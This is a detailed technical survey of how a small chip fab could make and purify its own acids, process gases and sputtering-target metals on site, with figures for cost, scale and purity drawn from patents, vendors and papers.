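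A producer can make these acids at full strength by dissolving purified gas in ultrapure water. Stein Jacobsen's laboratory at Harvard made concentrated hydrochloric acid this way between 1983 and 2008, using compressed gas and a 5-litre fluoropolymer bottle. According to Savillex, the acid contained less than 0.5 ppt of every element the laboratory checked, but these were rare elements of interest to geologists and did not include iron or sodium.

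Hydrofluoric acid starts as hydrogen fluoride gas, which producers make by heating the mineral fluorspar with sulfuric acid. Arsenic from the ore tends to evaporate with the hydrogen fluoride, because arsenic trifluoride boils at only about 60°C. Producers therefore first oxidise the arsenic into a compound that stays in the liquid.

Ammonia also dissolves readily in water. The patent *Point-of-use ammonia purification for electronic component manufacture* states that the impurities in liquid ammonia vary widely with its source and handling. Clark, Baird and Hoffman (1999), in *Manufacture of High Precision Electronic Components with Ultra-High Purity Liquids*, pass ammonia through a small distillation column and a membrane filter, then into a mist of ultrapure water.

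Sulfuric acid boils at about 330°C, which is too hot for fluoropolymers, but a vacuum lowers its boiling point. *Distillation method and apparatus for reprocessing sulfuric acid* (Dobson and McCormick, 1990) describes a system that cleans used acid inside the fab. The first flask boils off water and other volatile compounds, while dilute acid trickling down a packed column catches any sulfuric acid vapour. The second flask distils the acid itself at about 5 torr, less than 1% of atmospheric pressure, where it boils at roughly 180°C. The thin vapour also carries fewer particles out of the liquid.

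The alternative is to purify sulfur trioxide, which boils at 45°C, and absorb it in clean acid and water. This avoids the high temperature but requires a source of sulfur trioxide. The microreactor that Procter & Gamble's partners built for the F³ Factory project could in principle supply it on a small scale.

Phosphoric acid can't be distilled in the ordinary way because it starts to lose water and change into other compounds at 213°C. A producer can instead purify phosphorus pentoxide and add it to water. Murphy notes that the American reagent standard allowed 100 ppm of lead in this oxide, while one supplier of high-purity reagents limited lead to 0.1 ppb, a million times less.

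Hydrogen peroxide decomposes when it is hot or contains metals. Industrial producers mostly make it with anthraquinone, an organic compound that leaves traces of carbon, and many add stabilisers that chipmakers don't want. They purify it with vacuum distillation, reverse osmosis, and ion-exchange resins, which swap metal ions for hydrogen ions. The resins need careful cooling and monitoring because peroxide attacks them and trapped iron can set off a runaway decomposition. Clark and colleagues propose an older route that avoids organic compounds. An electric current turns sulfuric acid into persulfuric acid, which reacts with water to form peroxide, and a vacuum column then separates the peroxide from the acid.

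Producers purify solvents such as acetone and isopropyl alcohol mostly by ordinary fractional distillation. Water is the main complication with isopropyl alcohol, since the two form an azeotrope containing about 12% water. A drying membrane or a bed of molecular sieve can remove the remaining water. The usual photoresist developer, tetramethylammonium hydroxide, breaks down when heated, so producers make it in an electrolytic cell with membranes that hold back impurities.

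### What the reference fab would use

The reference fab uses 87 tonnes of acids and bases and 54 tonnes of lithography chemicals (including peroxide) a year, based on consumption figures from Williams and colleagues. Assuming average densities of 1.3 and 1.0 kg per litre, this is about 180 and 150 litres a day. The total is 330 litres a day, or 10 litres per wafer.

The estimate could be far off, since the published figures that Williams and colleagues found would put the total anywhere from about 70 to 4,500 litres a day. Recent fabs are near the upper part of that range. The Circle Economy Foundation's *Developing a Circular Economy System for Electronic-Grade Sulfuric Acid* estimates that a new advanced fab in Taiwan produces 30,000 to 50,000 tons of spent acid a year. If such a fab starts 40,000 300 mm wafers a month, that is four to six times as much per square centimetre of wafer as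 the 87 tonnes implies. But advanced chips go through many more cleaning steps than the older chips a small fab would make.

If nitric, hydrochloric and hydrofluoric acid make up half of the acids and bases, the fab would need 90 litres of them a day. Savillex's larger still makes about 2 litres a day, so the fab would need about 46 stills to distil the acids once and 92 to distil them twice. Each still runs for about 43 hours before it needs refilling, so with 46 stills someone would have to refill one about every hour, day and night.

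The equipment would be affordable. Milestone estimates that its quartz still saves a typical laboratory $5,300 a month and pays for itself in less than four months, so it must cost less than about $21,000. At that price, 46 stills would cost just under $1 million, or $8 a wafer over ten years. The feed acid would cost more. Milestone puts reagent-grade nitric acid at $40 a litre and the ultrapure grade at $920. At those catalogue prices, 90 litres a day would cost about $110 a wafer for reagent grade and $2,500 for ultrapure.

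Bulk supply is far cheaper. Semiconductor Digest reports that chipmakers spent just over $2 billion on wet chemicals and specialty cleaning solutions in 2021. Divided over the area of silicon wafers shipped in 2025, that is about $7.50 per 200 mm wafer. If each wafer used 10 litres, the average price would be less than a dollar a litre. A small producer therefore has to start with industrial acid by the drum or tanker, or make its own, and put it through more rounds of purification.

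### When a column replaces the stills

Making roughly ten litres a day of any one acid takes five or more bench stills, and filling, draining and checking them becomes a nuisance. Beyond that point a continuous column is simpler, and it can be very small.

If the 90 litres a day are divided equally among the three acids, each column has to produce 30 litres a day. Returning half of the condensed acid to the column doubles the vapour needed, but a heater of about 2 kW could still supply the heat, and a column 5 cm across could carry the vapour at little more than half a metre a second. Boiling produces droplets, but the column's packing catches them and the returning acid washes them back down. A mist eliminator at the top catches most of the droplets that get through.

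Each acid would need its own column, made of quartz or fluoropolymer. As in other small plants, much of the cost would probably come from valves, sensors, ventilation and testing.

Some commercial distillers serve chipmakers from modest sites. Columbus Chemical's *Semiconductor Industry* describes nitric acid units in Arizona and Wisconsin whose product exceeds the "SEMI II" standard. At the other extreme, DFS's *Smarter and More Resilient Semiconductor Chemical Supply for Sustainability* (2022) presents worked examples of fabs that use 14,000 to 20,000 litres of ammonia solution a day. Even the lower figure is more than 40 times the reference fab's total use of wet chemicals.

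### Keeping the liquid clean

An acid distilled to 5 ppt of impurities may be less pure by the time it reaches the wafer, because its container can contaminate it. The National Bureau of Standards proceedings cite tests in which concentrations of some elements in pure water rose five- to tenfold during 30 days in Teflon or polyethylene bottles. According to Inorganic Ventures, long storage in high-density polyethylene can add parts per million of calcium, aluminium and titanium, partly because of catalysts left in the plastic.

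Experts disagree about the best container. Murphy preferred Teflon, while Inorganic Ventures found fluoropolymers less clean than their reputation suggests and recommends low-density polyethylene leached beforehand with nitric acid. Both the batches of plastic and the washing vary. Jacobsen found that his new fluoropolymer stills needed about five runs to remove most of their own contamination.

Air also contaminates acids. In one experiment that Murphy describes, half a litre of hydrochloric acid evaporated over eight days in an open beaker and picked up 2.3 to 4.1 micrograms of lead, equivalent to about 4 to 7 ppb. Using a covered container flushed with nitrogen, in a room with filtered air, reduced this to less than 0.2 micrograms. Leaded petrol made lead levels in the air unusually high at the time, but dust and skin are still widespread sources of iron and sodium.

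Distillation removes particles, but pumps, valves and bottle caps shed new ones. Dobson and McCormick admitted that nobody knew precisely where the particles in sulfuric acid came from. Fabs remove particles by pumping the liquid repeatedly through membrane filters. A producer that makes the chemical from a gas can filter the gas first, which helps because gases pass through much finer filters than liquids do. Clark and colleagues aim to remove particles larger than 5 nm this way.

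A small plant beside the fab has an advantage here because its product spends less time in containers. Clark and colleagues wanted to make each chemical about 30 cm from the tool that used it.

### Why on-site production stayed rare

Their patent, first filed in 1991, covers most of the acids and bases in a fab. Each unit would make 0.2 to 2 litres an hour, which suits a small fab. Seven units at the top rate would match the reference fab's 330 litres a day, roughly one unit for each chemical. The inventors wanted to avoid contamination from packaging and decay during storage, and they wanted chemicals that transport rules banned from the road, such as unstabilised peroxide.

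Ammonia solution is the clearest example of a chemical still made on site at fabs. According to Exentec's *Chemical Generation*, the company offers a system that makes the solution from ammonia gas and the fab's own water, and the same technology can make hydrofluoric and hydrochloric acid. DFS reports impurities below a detection limit of 10 ppt. Making the solution on site greatly reduces transport because 71% of it is water. DFS calculates that a fab using 14,000 litres a day could avoid about 500 tank-container trips a year. It also warns that urgent deliveries can cost two to four times the normal price.

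For most other chemicals, fabs continued to rely on suppliers. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Chemicals, gases, and handling for IC manufacturing*, process engineers once managed chemicals themselves, then handed the work to outside teams during the 1990s so they could concentrate on making chips. Changing a source or a recipe is expensive because the fab has to requalify its production line. Semiconductor Digest attributes the slow adoption of new cleaning methods to this expense.

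Semiconductor Digest's *Sulfuric acid recycling program under way* describes a scheme in which the supplier Olin kept ownership of the sulfuric acid it delivered to a fab in Phoenix and found other uses for it after the fab had used it. More recently, engineers have installed equipment in high-volume fabs to reclaim mixtures of sulfuric acid and peroxide, according to *Reduction of Process Chemicals and Energy Use in Single-Wafer Process Applications*. A fab with no supplier would have more reason to reclaim its acid, because its own small plant would then have to make less.

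## Process gases made and purified on site

Almost all fabs using 300 mm wafers consume enough nitrogen, their main gas, to need their own plant on site, according to *Invisible materials*, an article by Pilgrim and Stockman, two managers at the gas company Linde. The reference fab is far smaller, but it can make its own nitrogen too. Argon and the fluorine compounds are harder to produce on site.

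The table gives estimates of how much of each gas the reference fab uses, again based on the anonymous fab described by Williams and colleagues. A normal cubic metre (Nm³) is the amount of gas that fills a cubic metre at 0°C and atmospheric pressure.

| Gas | Reference fab, per year | Average flow | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 1,700 tonnes | 150 Nm³/h | Air |
| Oxygen | 11 tonnes | 0.9 Nm³/h | Air or water |
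| Argon | 6.4 tonnes | 0.4 Nm³/h | Air |
| Helium | 640 kg | 0.4 Nm³/h | Natural gas |
| Hydrogen | 170 kg | 0.2 Nm³/h | Water or natural gas |
| Fluorocarbons (C₂F₆, CHF₃ and CF₄) | 420 kg | – | Synthesis |
| Nitrous oxide | 270 kg | – | Synthesis |
| Ammonia gas | 45 kg | – | Synthesis |
| Silane | 29 kg | – | Synthesis |
| Nitrogen trifluoride | 9 kg | – | Synthesis |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | 1.6 kg | – | Synthesis |
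| Phosphine, arsine and diborane | 0.1 kg | – | Synthesis |

A United Nations report cited by Williams and colleagues gives about twice as much of the elemental gases per square centimetre. The figures for the two fluorides near the bottom are much less certain. *Life-cycle Assessment of Semiconductors* (Boyd, 2009) lists the inputs for several generations of logic chips, but the units in its tables are inconsistent, so only the ratios between gases are safe to use. At the 180 nm node, the fab uses about 11 times as much of each fluoride as of silane, so 29 kg of silane implies about 300 kg of each fluoride.

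### Nitrogen from air

Plants separate nitrogen from air in three ways. A cryogenic plant dries the air, removes its carbon dioxide, cools it until it liquefies, and distils the liquid. A pressure-swing adsorption (PSA) plant pushes compressed air through a tower of porous carbon, which takes up oxygen faster than nitrogen. When the tower fills, the plant releases the pressure to drive the oxygen out, while a second tower takes over. A membrane plant blows air through bundles of hollow plastic fibres, and oxygen leaks out through their walls faster than nitrogen.

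The table combines figures from Linde's *NITRON and NITRON E On-site Plants for Nitrogen*, Atlas Copco's *10 steps to a green and more efficient production* and the equipment vendor Minnuo.

| Method | Smallest practical output | Nitrogen purity | Electricity per Nm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Below 1 Nm³/h | 95 to 99.5% | 0.25 to 0.4 kWh |
| PSA | 1 Nm³/h | 95 to 99.999% | 0.3 to 0.5 kWh |
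| Cryogenic, one column | 250 Nm³/h | Up to 99.9995% | 0.2 to 0.35 kWh |
| Cryogenic, two columns | 700 Nm³/h | 99.99999% | – |

The electricity figures are rough. Minnuo gives the ranges for PSA and membranes without saying how they vary with purity, and purer gas takes more energy because the plant throws away more of its compressed air. The cryogenic figure is based on Linde's claim that its one-column plants use 30% less energy than PSA.

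Cryogenic plants have a larger minimum size because heat leaks in through the walls, and a small cold box has more wall area per cubic metre of gas. Linde surrounds its small columns with a vacuum to reduce the leak. Delivered liquid nitrogen also provides part of the cooling in some of its plants, but a fab without suppliers would need the optional expansion turbine instead. Plants built for chipmakers are larger still. The smallest in Air Liquide's *Electronics Carrier Gas Yard* (2026) makes 4,000 Nm³ an hour, enough for 26 reference fabs.

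PSA therefore suits the reference fab's 150 Nm³ an hour, and it already works at this size in university cleanrooms. According to Catalano (2026), in *Nitrogen generator cost question*, Stanford's generator supplies 70 cubic feet a minute, or about 110 Nm³ an hour, at 99.996% purity. At about twice that flow, purity falls to 99.95%, which raises impurities from 40 ppm to 500 ppm. The equipment cost about $450,000 and installation at least as much again. Spread over ten years of the reference fab's output, $900,000 comes to $7.50 a wafer.

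The University of Illinois has run its cleanroom on PSA nitrogen since 2024. Collins (2026), in *Nitrogen Generator for Cleanroom Operations*, reports purity problems only when leaks in the pipework made it hard for the generator to meet demand. Maintenance consists mainly of replacing the activated carbon after about 8,000 hours and changing small filters. But the compressor, dehumidifier and other supporting equipment often cost as much as the generator.

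Based on Minnuo's figures, making the reference fab's nitrogen would take 45 to 75 kW, or 7 to 12% of the fab's electricity. This roughly agrees with a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate, cited by Williams and colleagues, that fabs use 7% of their electricity to produce liquid nitrogen.

A small fab could probably manage with much less nitrogen. When the University of Houston stopped paying for liquid nitrogen, its cleanroom switched to about four tanks of compressed gas a week. Chang (2024), in *Suggestion for nitrogen generator*, recalls that the biggest waste was purging vacuum pumps day and night. He fitted a valve to one older machine so users could turn the purge off. A research cleanroom processes few wafers, so this doesn't show how far a working fab could cut its use, but pumps and leaks clearly account for a large share of the nitrogen used.

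### Oxygen and argon

Oxygen is easy to separate from air, but equipment small enough for the reference fab is hard to buy. Air Liquide's ultra-pure oxygen units start at 120 Nm³ an hour, more than 100 times what the fab uses. Splitting water is a better match. It produces one volume of oxygen for every two of hydrogen. If the fab's polysilicon supplier replaces its lost hydrogen this way, as an open-loop plant might, its electrolyser would also make about 1.1 Nm³ of oxygen an hour, enough for the fab. This oxygen would contain almost no argon or methane, and a catalyst and a dryer could remove the traces of hydrogen and water.

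Argon has no such alternative source. It makes up 0.93% of air, so the air entering the fab's nitrogen plant contains at least four times as much argon as the fab uses. But argon boils at −186°C and oxygen at −183°C, so a column needs 90 to 180 stages to separate them well. A small column needs as many stages as a large one, and producing argon also requires an oxygen column that the fab would otherwise not need. Pilgrim and Stockman write that smaller plants often can't produce argon economically. In Air Liquide's range, only plants making 40,000 to 65,000 Nm³ of nitrogen an hour also produce argon.

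A small producer could shorten the column. Older air separation plants distilled argon until only a few percent of oxygen remained, then added hydrogen and passed the mixture over a catalyst, which turned the oxygen into water. Adsorption might replace the column. *Design of an industrial multi-bed VPSA unit for argon concentration* simulated cycles with one to three beds and found that working under a vacuum gave purer argon and recovered more of it. But each bed then produced less and used more energy, and the simulation doesn't show whether a real unit could reach the purity a fab needs.

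### Hydrogen from water

Producers make hydrogen by reacting natural gas with steam or by splitting water with electricity. Linde offers both kinds of plant to chipmakers in *Gases and Tailored Services for Wafer Fabs*. Electrolysis suits a small fab better because it needs no gas supply and works at any size:

2H₂O → 2H₂ + O₂

Praxair's *On-Site Generation of Electronics Gases* lists hydrogen generators that start at 50 Nm³ an hour, over 200 times the reference fab's use. The fab needs only 3.7 litres a minute, about what a laboratory electrolyser makes. Producing that much would take just over 1 kW, at about 5 kWh per Nm³.

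A palladium membrane can then remove practically everything except hydrogen. Hydrogen molecules split into atoms on the hot metal, the atoms move through it, and they recombine into molecules on the other side. Other gases don't dissolve in palladium, so they stay behind. The flow through each square metre is:

J = Φ × (√p₁ − √p₂) / t

Here p₁ and p₂ are the hydrogen pressures on the two sides, t is the thickness of the metal and Φ is its permeability, about 10⁻⁸ mol per metre per second per √Pa for a palladium-silver alloy at 400°C. With 10 bar on one side and 1 bar on the other, the reference fab would need about 200 cm² of membrane 50 micrometres thick. This is roughly the area of a paperback cover and contains about 12 g of metal. The main risk is a pinhole, which lets impurities through. Sulfur compounds also poison the surface, but hydrogen made from clean water contains hardly any.

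### How purifiers work

Fabs usually purify their gases again after delivery. The equipment maker MKS writes that nitrogen and argon normally arrive 99.999% pure, with 10 ppm of impurities. Chips at the 130 nm node need bulk gases with no more than about 1 ppb of each common impurity, so a purifier has to remove most of what remains. Some purifiers serve the whole fab, while point-of-use purifiers sit beside a single tool.

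A heated getter is a steel vessel filled with a zirconium alloy at about 400°C. The gas warms up and flows past the alloy, whose surface bonds with almost any molecule that isn't a noble gas. The heat drives the captured atoms into the metal, which frees the surface to capture more. The gas then cools and passes through a fine filter that stops metal particles. In tests described in SAES Pure Gas' *PS4 MonoTorr*, such a getter reduced impurities from a few parts per million to parts per trillion.

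Unheated adsorbents hold impurities only on their surfaces, so they fill sooner. SAES Pure Gas notes that they also don't remove nitrogen or methane from noble gases. Catalysts make impurities react, for example by combining oxygen with hydrogen to form water, and a bed of adsorbent then collects the products.

A cryogenic trap is an adsorbent, such as charcoal, cooled with liquid nitrogen so that it holds many gases that would pass through it at room temperature. Without the adsorbent, a trap at −196°C freezes out xenon, but trace levels of oxygen, nitrogen and methane pass through.

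| Purifier | Gas it needs at the inlet | Impurities at the outlet | When it is exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated getter | Less than 10 ppm of impurities | Below 1 ppb | Replace the metal |
| Unheated adsorbent | Less than 10 ppm | About 1 ppb or less | Replace or regenerate |
| Catalyst and adsorbent | Up to about 1% oxygen | Below 1 ppb with a good adsorbent, but traces of hydrogen may remain | Heat the adsorbent to dry it |
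| Cryogenic trap | Dry gas with a few ppm | Below 1 ppb | Warm the trap to empty it |

The inlet limits for getters and adsorbents come from Servomex, which sells gas analysers, and SAES Pure Gas's *MicroTorr Manual*. The catalyst has a limit because each 1% of oxygen heats the gas by about 165°C as it reacts. Air Liquide combines several of these methods to reduce impurities to below 1 ppb, at flows from 1 to about 20,000 Nm³ an hour.

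The best independent test of a getter comes from physicists who needed pure xenon for particle detectors. In *Study of a zirconium getter for purification of xenon gas*, Dobi, Leonard and colleagues (2010) added 1 ppm by weight of oxygen or nitrogen to xenon and passed it once through a small commercial getter. Both impurities fell below their detection limits of 0.12 ppb for oxygen and 0.95 ppb for nitrogen.

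Methane was harder to remove. At 400°C, the getter removed more than 99.98% of it at 2.5 litres a minute but only 92.5% at 10 litres a minute. Dobi and colleagues think the heavy xenon cooled the getter. At 450°C, it removed 98.8% of the methane at 10 litres a minute.

### When a purifier can make up for a cruder supply

A small producer doesn't need an ultra-pure gas plant if a purifier beside the tool can remove the impurities the plant leaves in the gas. Whether this works depends on the impurity and how much of it reaches the purifier. The unit that Dobi and colleagues tested can absorb about 40 g of oxygen in its lifetime, but only 2 to 3 g of nitrogen and 0.2 g of methane. The table shows how long the unit would last at a steady flow of 5 litres a minute, with one impurity at a time (in ppm by volume).

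| Impurity | At 1 ppm | At 10 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 11 years | 13 months |
| Nitrogen | 7 to 11 months | 3 to 5 weeks |
| Methane | 6 weeks | 4 days |

The purifier makes a cruder nitrogen supply pure enough when the impurity is oxygen at a few parts per million. A one-column cryogenic plant makes nitrogen with 5 ppm of impurities, the highest impurity level covered by SEMI's *Test Method for Determining Inert Gas Purifier Capacity*.

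PSA nitrogen at 40 ppm is not pure enough for this. Stanford still uses liquid nitrogen where it needs higher purity, though its liquid nitrogen consumption fell by about 80% when the generator started. If a fifth of the reference fab's nitrogen has to be ultra-pure, that part carries about 15 kg of oxygen a year, enough to saturate 380 of the small getters. A catalyst can first remove most of the oxygen by reacting it with hydrogen. Compressed Air Best Practices notes that plants rarely take this step and that it leaves some hydrogen in the gas, but a getter can absorb hydrogen. The reaction would add about 1% to the fab's hydrogen use.

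A PSA generator followed by a catalyst, a dryer and a getter could therefore supply the whole fab. The nitrogen would still contain about 1% argon, because the porous carbon hardly separates the two gases and getters do not absorb noble gases. The argon does no harm when the nitrogen is used to keep air away from the wafer.

Entegris' *GateKeeper® HGU Heated Getter Purifiers* lists less than 1 ppb of hydrocarbons in purified nitrogen but gives no hydrocarbon figure for purified hydrogen. Hydrogen made from natural gas can contain methane, so a fab relying on getters should make its hydrogen from water or use a palladium membrane. Getters also can't clean oxygen, silane or fluorine, because the hot zirconium would react with the gas. The producer therefore has to remove impurities such as phosphine from silane before delivery.

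A getter may also wear out without warning. Dobi and colleagues tested a cartridge that had been used for about two years. It still removed oxygen but let through nearly all the nitrogen and methane, while its status light showed "good". The light depends on the metal's electrical resistance, which rises as the metal absorbs oxygen but hardly changes with nitrogen. A small fab therefore needs its own gas analyser, another cost that doesn't shrink with the size of the plant.

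### Silane and ammonia

Silane is easy to add to a plant that already makes polysilicon. The catalytic steps described earlier add up to:

4SiHCl₃ → SiH₄ + 3SiCl₄

Making the reference fab's 29 kg of silane a year would take about 500 kg of trichlorosilane, less than 2% of what an open-loop plant would use to make the fab's polysilicon. Union Carbide's 100-tonne unit showed that distillation makes silane pure enough for chips. There seems to be no published record of a plant making tens of kilograms a year, but the reaction involves no solids, and a plant that small could run for a few days at a time and store the gas. Storage is the main danger, because silane can catch fire on contact with air.

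Ammonia is usually made by combining nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure over an iron catalyst. The fab uses only 45 kg a year as a gas, but its cleaning solution contains about another 800 kg, so it needs a total of 2.3 kg a day, which is pilot-plant scale. Commercial equipment for purifying ammonia is much too large. Praxair's smallest unit handles 1,000 litres of gas a minute and would process the 45 kg the fab uses as a gas each year in an hour. The small distillation column and filter that Clark and colleagues designed for cleaning solutions would be a better starting point.

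On-site generators also exist for some toxic hydrides, the group that includes arsine and phosphine. Fabs want them because gas made as the tool uses it doesn't have to be transported or stored in cylinders.

### Fluorine and the gases made from it

Fluorine is the best example of a made gas that fabs have moved on site. Deposition tools coat their own chambers as well as the wafer, and fluorine turns the unwanted film into a gas that the pumps can remove. Many fabs get the fluorine from nitrogen trifluoride, which is safer to ship and breaks down in a plasma. An on-site generator instead passes a current through hydrogen fluoride dissolved in a molten salt:

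2HF → H₂ + F₂

Stockman reports that Linde has installed more than 30 such generators, with capacities from 1 to over 100 tons a year, and that they have replaced both fluorine cylinders and bulk nitrogen trifluoride. At the fab of one customer, STMicroelectronics, one cylinder of hydrogen fluoride supplies as much fluorine as 100 high-pressure fluorine cylinders, according to Silicon Semiconductor. At the large end of the range, Linde announced what it called the world's largest on-site fluorine plant for SK Hynix's M14 memory fab in Korea.

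Adoption is still limited. Thirty generators are few compared with the number of fabs, and some of them are outside the chip industry. Pilgrim and Stockman still list nitrogen trifluoride among the gases that leading fabs receive in shipping containers.

One of Praxair's smallest fluorine generators would be enough for the reference fab, so size is not the obstacle. It makes 80 litres an hour, or 1.2 tonnes a year, at a purity of 99.9%. Replacing the fab's nitrogen trifluoride and C₂F₆, and making its tungsten hexafluoride, would take about 160 kg of fluorine a year, or about 530 kg with the larger amounts implied by Boyd's ratios.

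Tungsten hexafluoride forms when fluorine passes over hot tungsten powder:

W + 3F₂ → WF₆

Tungsten hexafluoride boils at 17°C, so a producer can distil it close to room temperature. Molybdenum, a common impurity in tungsten, forms a fluoride that boils at about 34°C, a large enough difference for a distillation column to separate the two.

Nitrogen trifluoride is harder to purify. Producers make it from ammonia and fluorine, or by electrolysis of a molten salt containing nitrogen and fluorine. Carbon electrodes can add carbon tetrafluoride, which boils within about 1°C of nitrogen trifluoride, so ordinary distillation barely separates the two. This impurity matters little for cleaning chambers, because fabs already use carbon tetrafluoride for etching. A small fab can also avoid nitrogen trifluoride by using fluorine directly.

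### The hardest gases to make on a small scale

A small producer cannot recover helium or neon, because helium comes from a few rich natural gas fields and neon from the very large volumes of air that the largest separation plants process.

The fab needs argon to sputter its metal wiring. Making argon on site is possible but awkward, because the smallest commercial argon plants are hundreds of times too large. It may be easier to collect the argon leaving the sputtering tools, clean it with a getter and use it again, since the metal film takes up almost none of the gas. Argon also keeps indefinitely in steel cylinders, and about 360 large ones would hold a year's supply.

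Equipment for making fluorine compounds comes in small sizes, but hydrogen fluoride and fluorine attack glass, most plastics and human tissue. A leak can kill, so even a generator serving one small fab needs nickel alloys, scrubbers, leak detectors and a trained crew. Making the fluorocarbons requires more reactions and more distillation columns, for 420 kg of product a year. A fab whose chip features are several micrometres wide could replace some of the fluorocarbons with acid etching, as the industry did in the 1960s.

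## High-purity metals for sputtering targets

Fabs use argon mainly for sputtering metal films onto wafers. Inside a vacuum chamber, a high voltage strips electrons from argon atoms and drives the resulting ions into the target, where they knock out the metal atoms that coat the wafer. The reference fab would need only about 20 kg of target metal a year.

Sputtering hardly purifies the metal. Suppose a target contains an impurity that the ions dislodge half as easily as the main metal. At first the impurity leaves more slowly than the metal, so it builds up in the top few layers of atoms. Once its concentration there has doubled, it leaves as fast as the receding surface exposes it. From then on, the atoms leaving the target have the same composition as the target. The main exceptions are gases such as oxygen, because the pumps remove some of them.

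### Metals and their limits

Aluminium was the standard wiring metal until the late 1990s, usually with titanium beneath it to keep it from reacting with the silicon. Makers of advanced logic chips then changed to copper, which conducts better but shortens carrier lifetimes if it gets into the silicon. A tantalum barrier around each wire keeps the copper out.

| Metal | Use | Usual purity of targets |
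|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | Wiring in older chips | 5N to 5N5 |
| Titanium | Barrier under aluminium | 4N5 to 5N5 |
| Tungsten | Transistor gates | 5N |
| Copper | First layer of copper wiring | 6N |
| Tantalum | Barrier around copper | 4N5 or better |
| Cobalt | Transistor gates | 5N |

In this notation, 4N5 means 99.995%. All the purities except aluminium's come from *Sputtering Targets*, a product guide from the Japanese company JX Advanced Metals. The company says it has about 65% of the world market for semiconductor targets.

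These purity figures exclude gases. ASTM's *Standard Specification for High Purity Titanium Sputtering Targets* (1997) limits the total of 23 listed elements in 5N titanium to 10 ppm, but oxygen is not one of them. The patent *Highly Pure Titanium and Process for Producing the Same* (1990) allows up to 200 ppm of oxygen.

Some metallic impurities have much stricter individual limits. For tungsten targets, ULVAC's *Sputtering Targets for Semiconductors* lists at most 0.1 ppm each of sodium and potassium, and 0.5 ppb each of uranium and thorium.

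The sodium limit matters even for old chips. A tungsten film 0.1 µm thick with 0.1 ppm of sodium contains 5 × 10¹¹ sodium atoms per square centimetre. In practice only some of them would move into the gate oxide, but if they all moved into one 100 nm thick, they would shift the transistor's threshold voltage by 2.3 volts.

Uranium and thorium give off alpha particles, which can leave enough charge in the silicon to flip a memory bit. At ULVAC's limit, one uranium-238 atom decays about every 26 years in a square centimetre of the same film. With a thousand times as much uranium, one would decay about every ten days. A simple logic chip a tenth of that area could probably tolerate this, but a large memory chip might not.

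### How much metal the reference fab would use

A film one micrometre thick on all 12,000 of the fab's wafers has a volume of 377 cm³, equivalent to 1.0 kg of aluminium or 6.3 kg of tantalum.

The fab has to buy several times as much target metal, by weight, as ends up in the film. Magnets behind the target concentrate the ions in a ring, where they wear a groove. The operator has to replace the target before the groove cuts through, and by then a flat target has typically lost less than 30% of its metal. The table is based on the assumptions that the target loses 30% and that half the sputtered atoms land on wafers while the rest coat the chamber. Each kilogram of film therefore requires 6.7 kg of target.

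The film thicknesses are assumptions for an aluminium process with three layers of wiring and a copper process with six. Each target is 300 mm across and 12.7 mm thick.

| Metal | Total film thickness | Metal on wafers, per year | Target metal, per year | Weight of one target | Targets per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 2 µm | 2.0 kg | 14 kg | 2.4 kg | 5.6 |
| Titanium | 0.2 µm | 0.34 kg | 2.3 kg | 4.0 kg | 0.6 |
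| Tungsten | 0.1 µm | 0.73 kg | 4.9 kg | 17 kg | 0.3 |
| Copper | 0.6 µm | 2.0 kg | 14 kg | 8.0 kg | 1.7 |
| Tantalum | 0.15 µm | 0.94 kg | 6.3 kg | 15 kg | 0.4 |
| Cobalt | 0.02 µm | 0.07 kg | 0.4 kg | 8.0 kg | 0.06 |

An aluminium process would use about 21 kg a year of the first three metals, and a copper process about 20 kg a year of the last three. A different recipe could easily change these totals by a factor of three. If the fab sent its worn targets back for refining, it would lose only about 6 kg a year.

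The copper figure covers only the sputtered seed layer, because fabs electroplate the rest of the wire onto it. Five micrometres of plated copper would add 17 kg.

The smallest useful batch is one target, because a sputtering tool needs a whole target no matter how few wafers it coats. One tungsten target would last the reference fab more than three years.

### Refining copper from 4N to 6N

Electrorefining uses a current to dissolve copper from an impure plate, the anode, and deposit it on another plate, the cathode:

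Anode: Cu → Cu²⁺ + 2e⁻

Cathode: Cu²⁺ + 2e⁻ → Cu

Iron and nickel also dissolve, but they are harder to deposit than copper, so most of both should stay in the solution. Silver is the main metal that deposits with the copper, because it is even easier to deposit.

Large refineries use a sulfate solution, which leaves sulfur in the copper. Kekki, Aromaa and Forsen (2015), in *Copper Deposition on Stainless Steel Sheets in Copper Nitrate Solution*, report that this usually gives about 99.998% copper and can't reach much beyond 5N5. Nitrate solutions avoid the sulfur but have a side reaction at the cathode:

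NO₃⁻ + 3H⁺ + 2e⁻ → HNO₂ + H₂O

This uses up acid, and if the solution isn't acidic enough, brittle copper oxide deposits instead of metal. Kekki and colleagues recommend a pH of 1.4 to 1.7. They refined copper for four days at a time in a 3-litre glass cell, which would deposit about 30 g on each cathode. Their purest copper was 99.9993%, short of 6N, made with 40 g of copper per litre of solution and a current density of 100 amperes per square metre.

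A simple cell can do much worse. Tabirao and Luistro (2026), in *Effects of Current Density, Electrolyte Agitation, and Electrolyte Concentration on Copper Electrorefining*, raised the purity only from 99.81% to 99.90% in a beaker with 450 ml of solution. The solution, which they made by dissolving copper plates in nitric acid, contained 68 ppm of iron. Pumping the liquid around the cell and using a moderate copper concentration both helped.

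Cleaning the solution makes the largest difference. Shindo and Takemoto (2012), in *Ultrahigh-purity copper and process for producing the same*, a patent from a predecessor of JX Advanced Metals, describe a process with five steps:

1. A current dissolves copper from a 50 kg anode into nitric acid. A membrane that blocks positive ions keeps the dissolved metals away from the cathode.
2. The operator draws off the solution and adds a trace of copper chloride, which turns silver and some other impurities into solid chlorides.
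3. Activated carbon soaks up these chlorides, and a filter removes the carbon.
4. The cleaned solution goes to the cathode side, where the copper deposits at 100 amperes per square metre.
5. Melting the copper in a vacuum drives off sodium, potassium and chlorine.

A 100-litre solution containing 10 kg of copper yielded about 8 kg of it. That is the weight of one target, though machining would waste some of the copper.

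| | Kekki and colleagues | Shindo and Takemoto |
|---|---|---|
| Silver, before and after | 10 ppm → 1 to 3 ppm | 7.8 ppm → below 0.005 ppm |
| Sulfur, before and after | 4 ppm → 0.25 to 1.7 ppm | 3.1 ppm → below 0.005 ppm |
| Iron, before and after | 0.2 to 1 ppm, about the same | 0.3 ppm → below 0.001 ppm |
| Final purity, excluding gases in the second case | 99.9993% | 8N |

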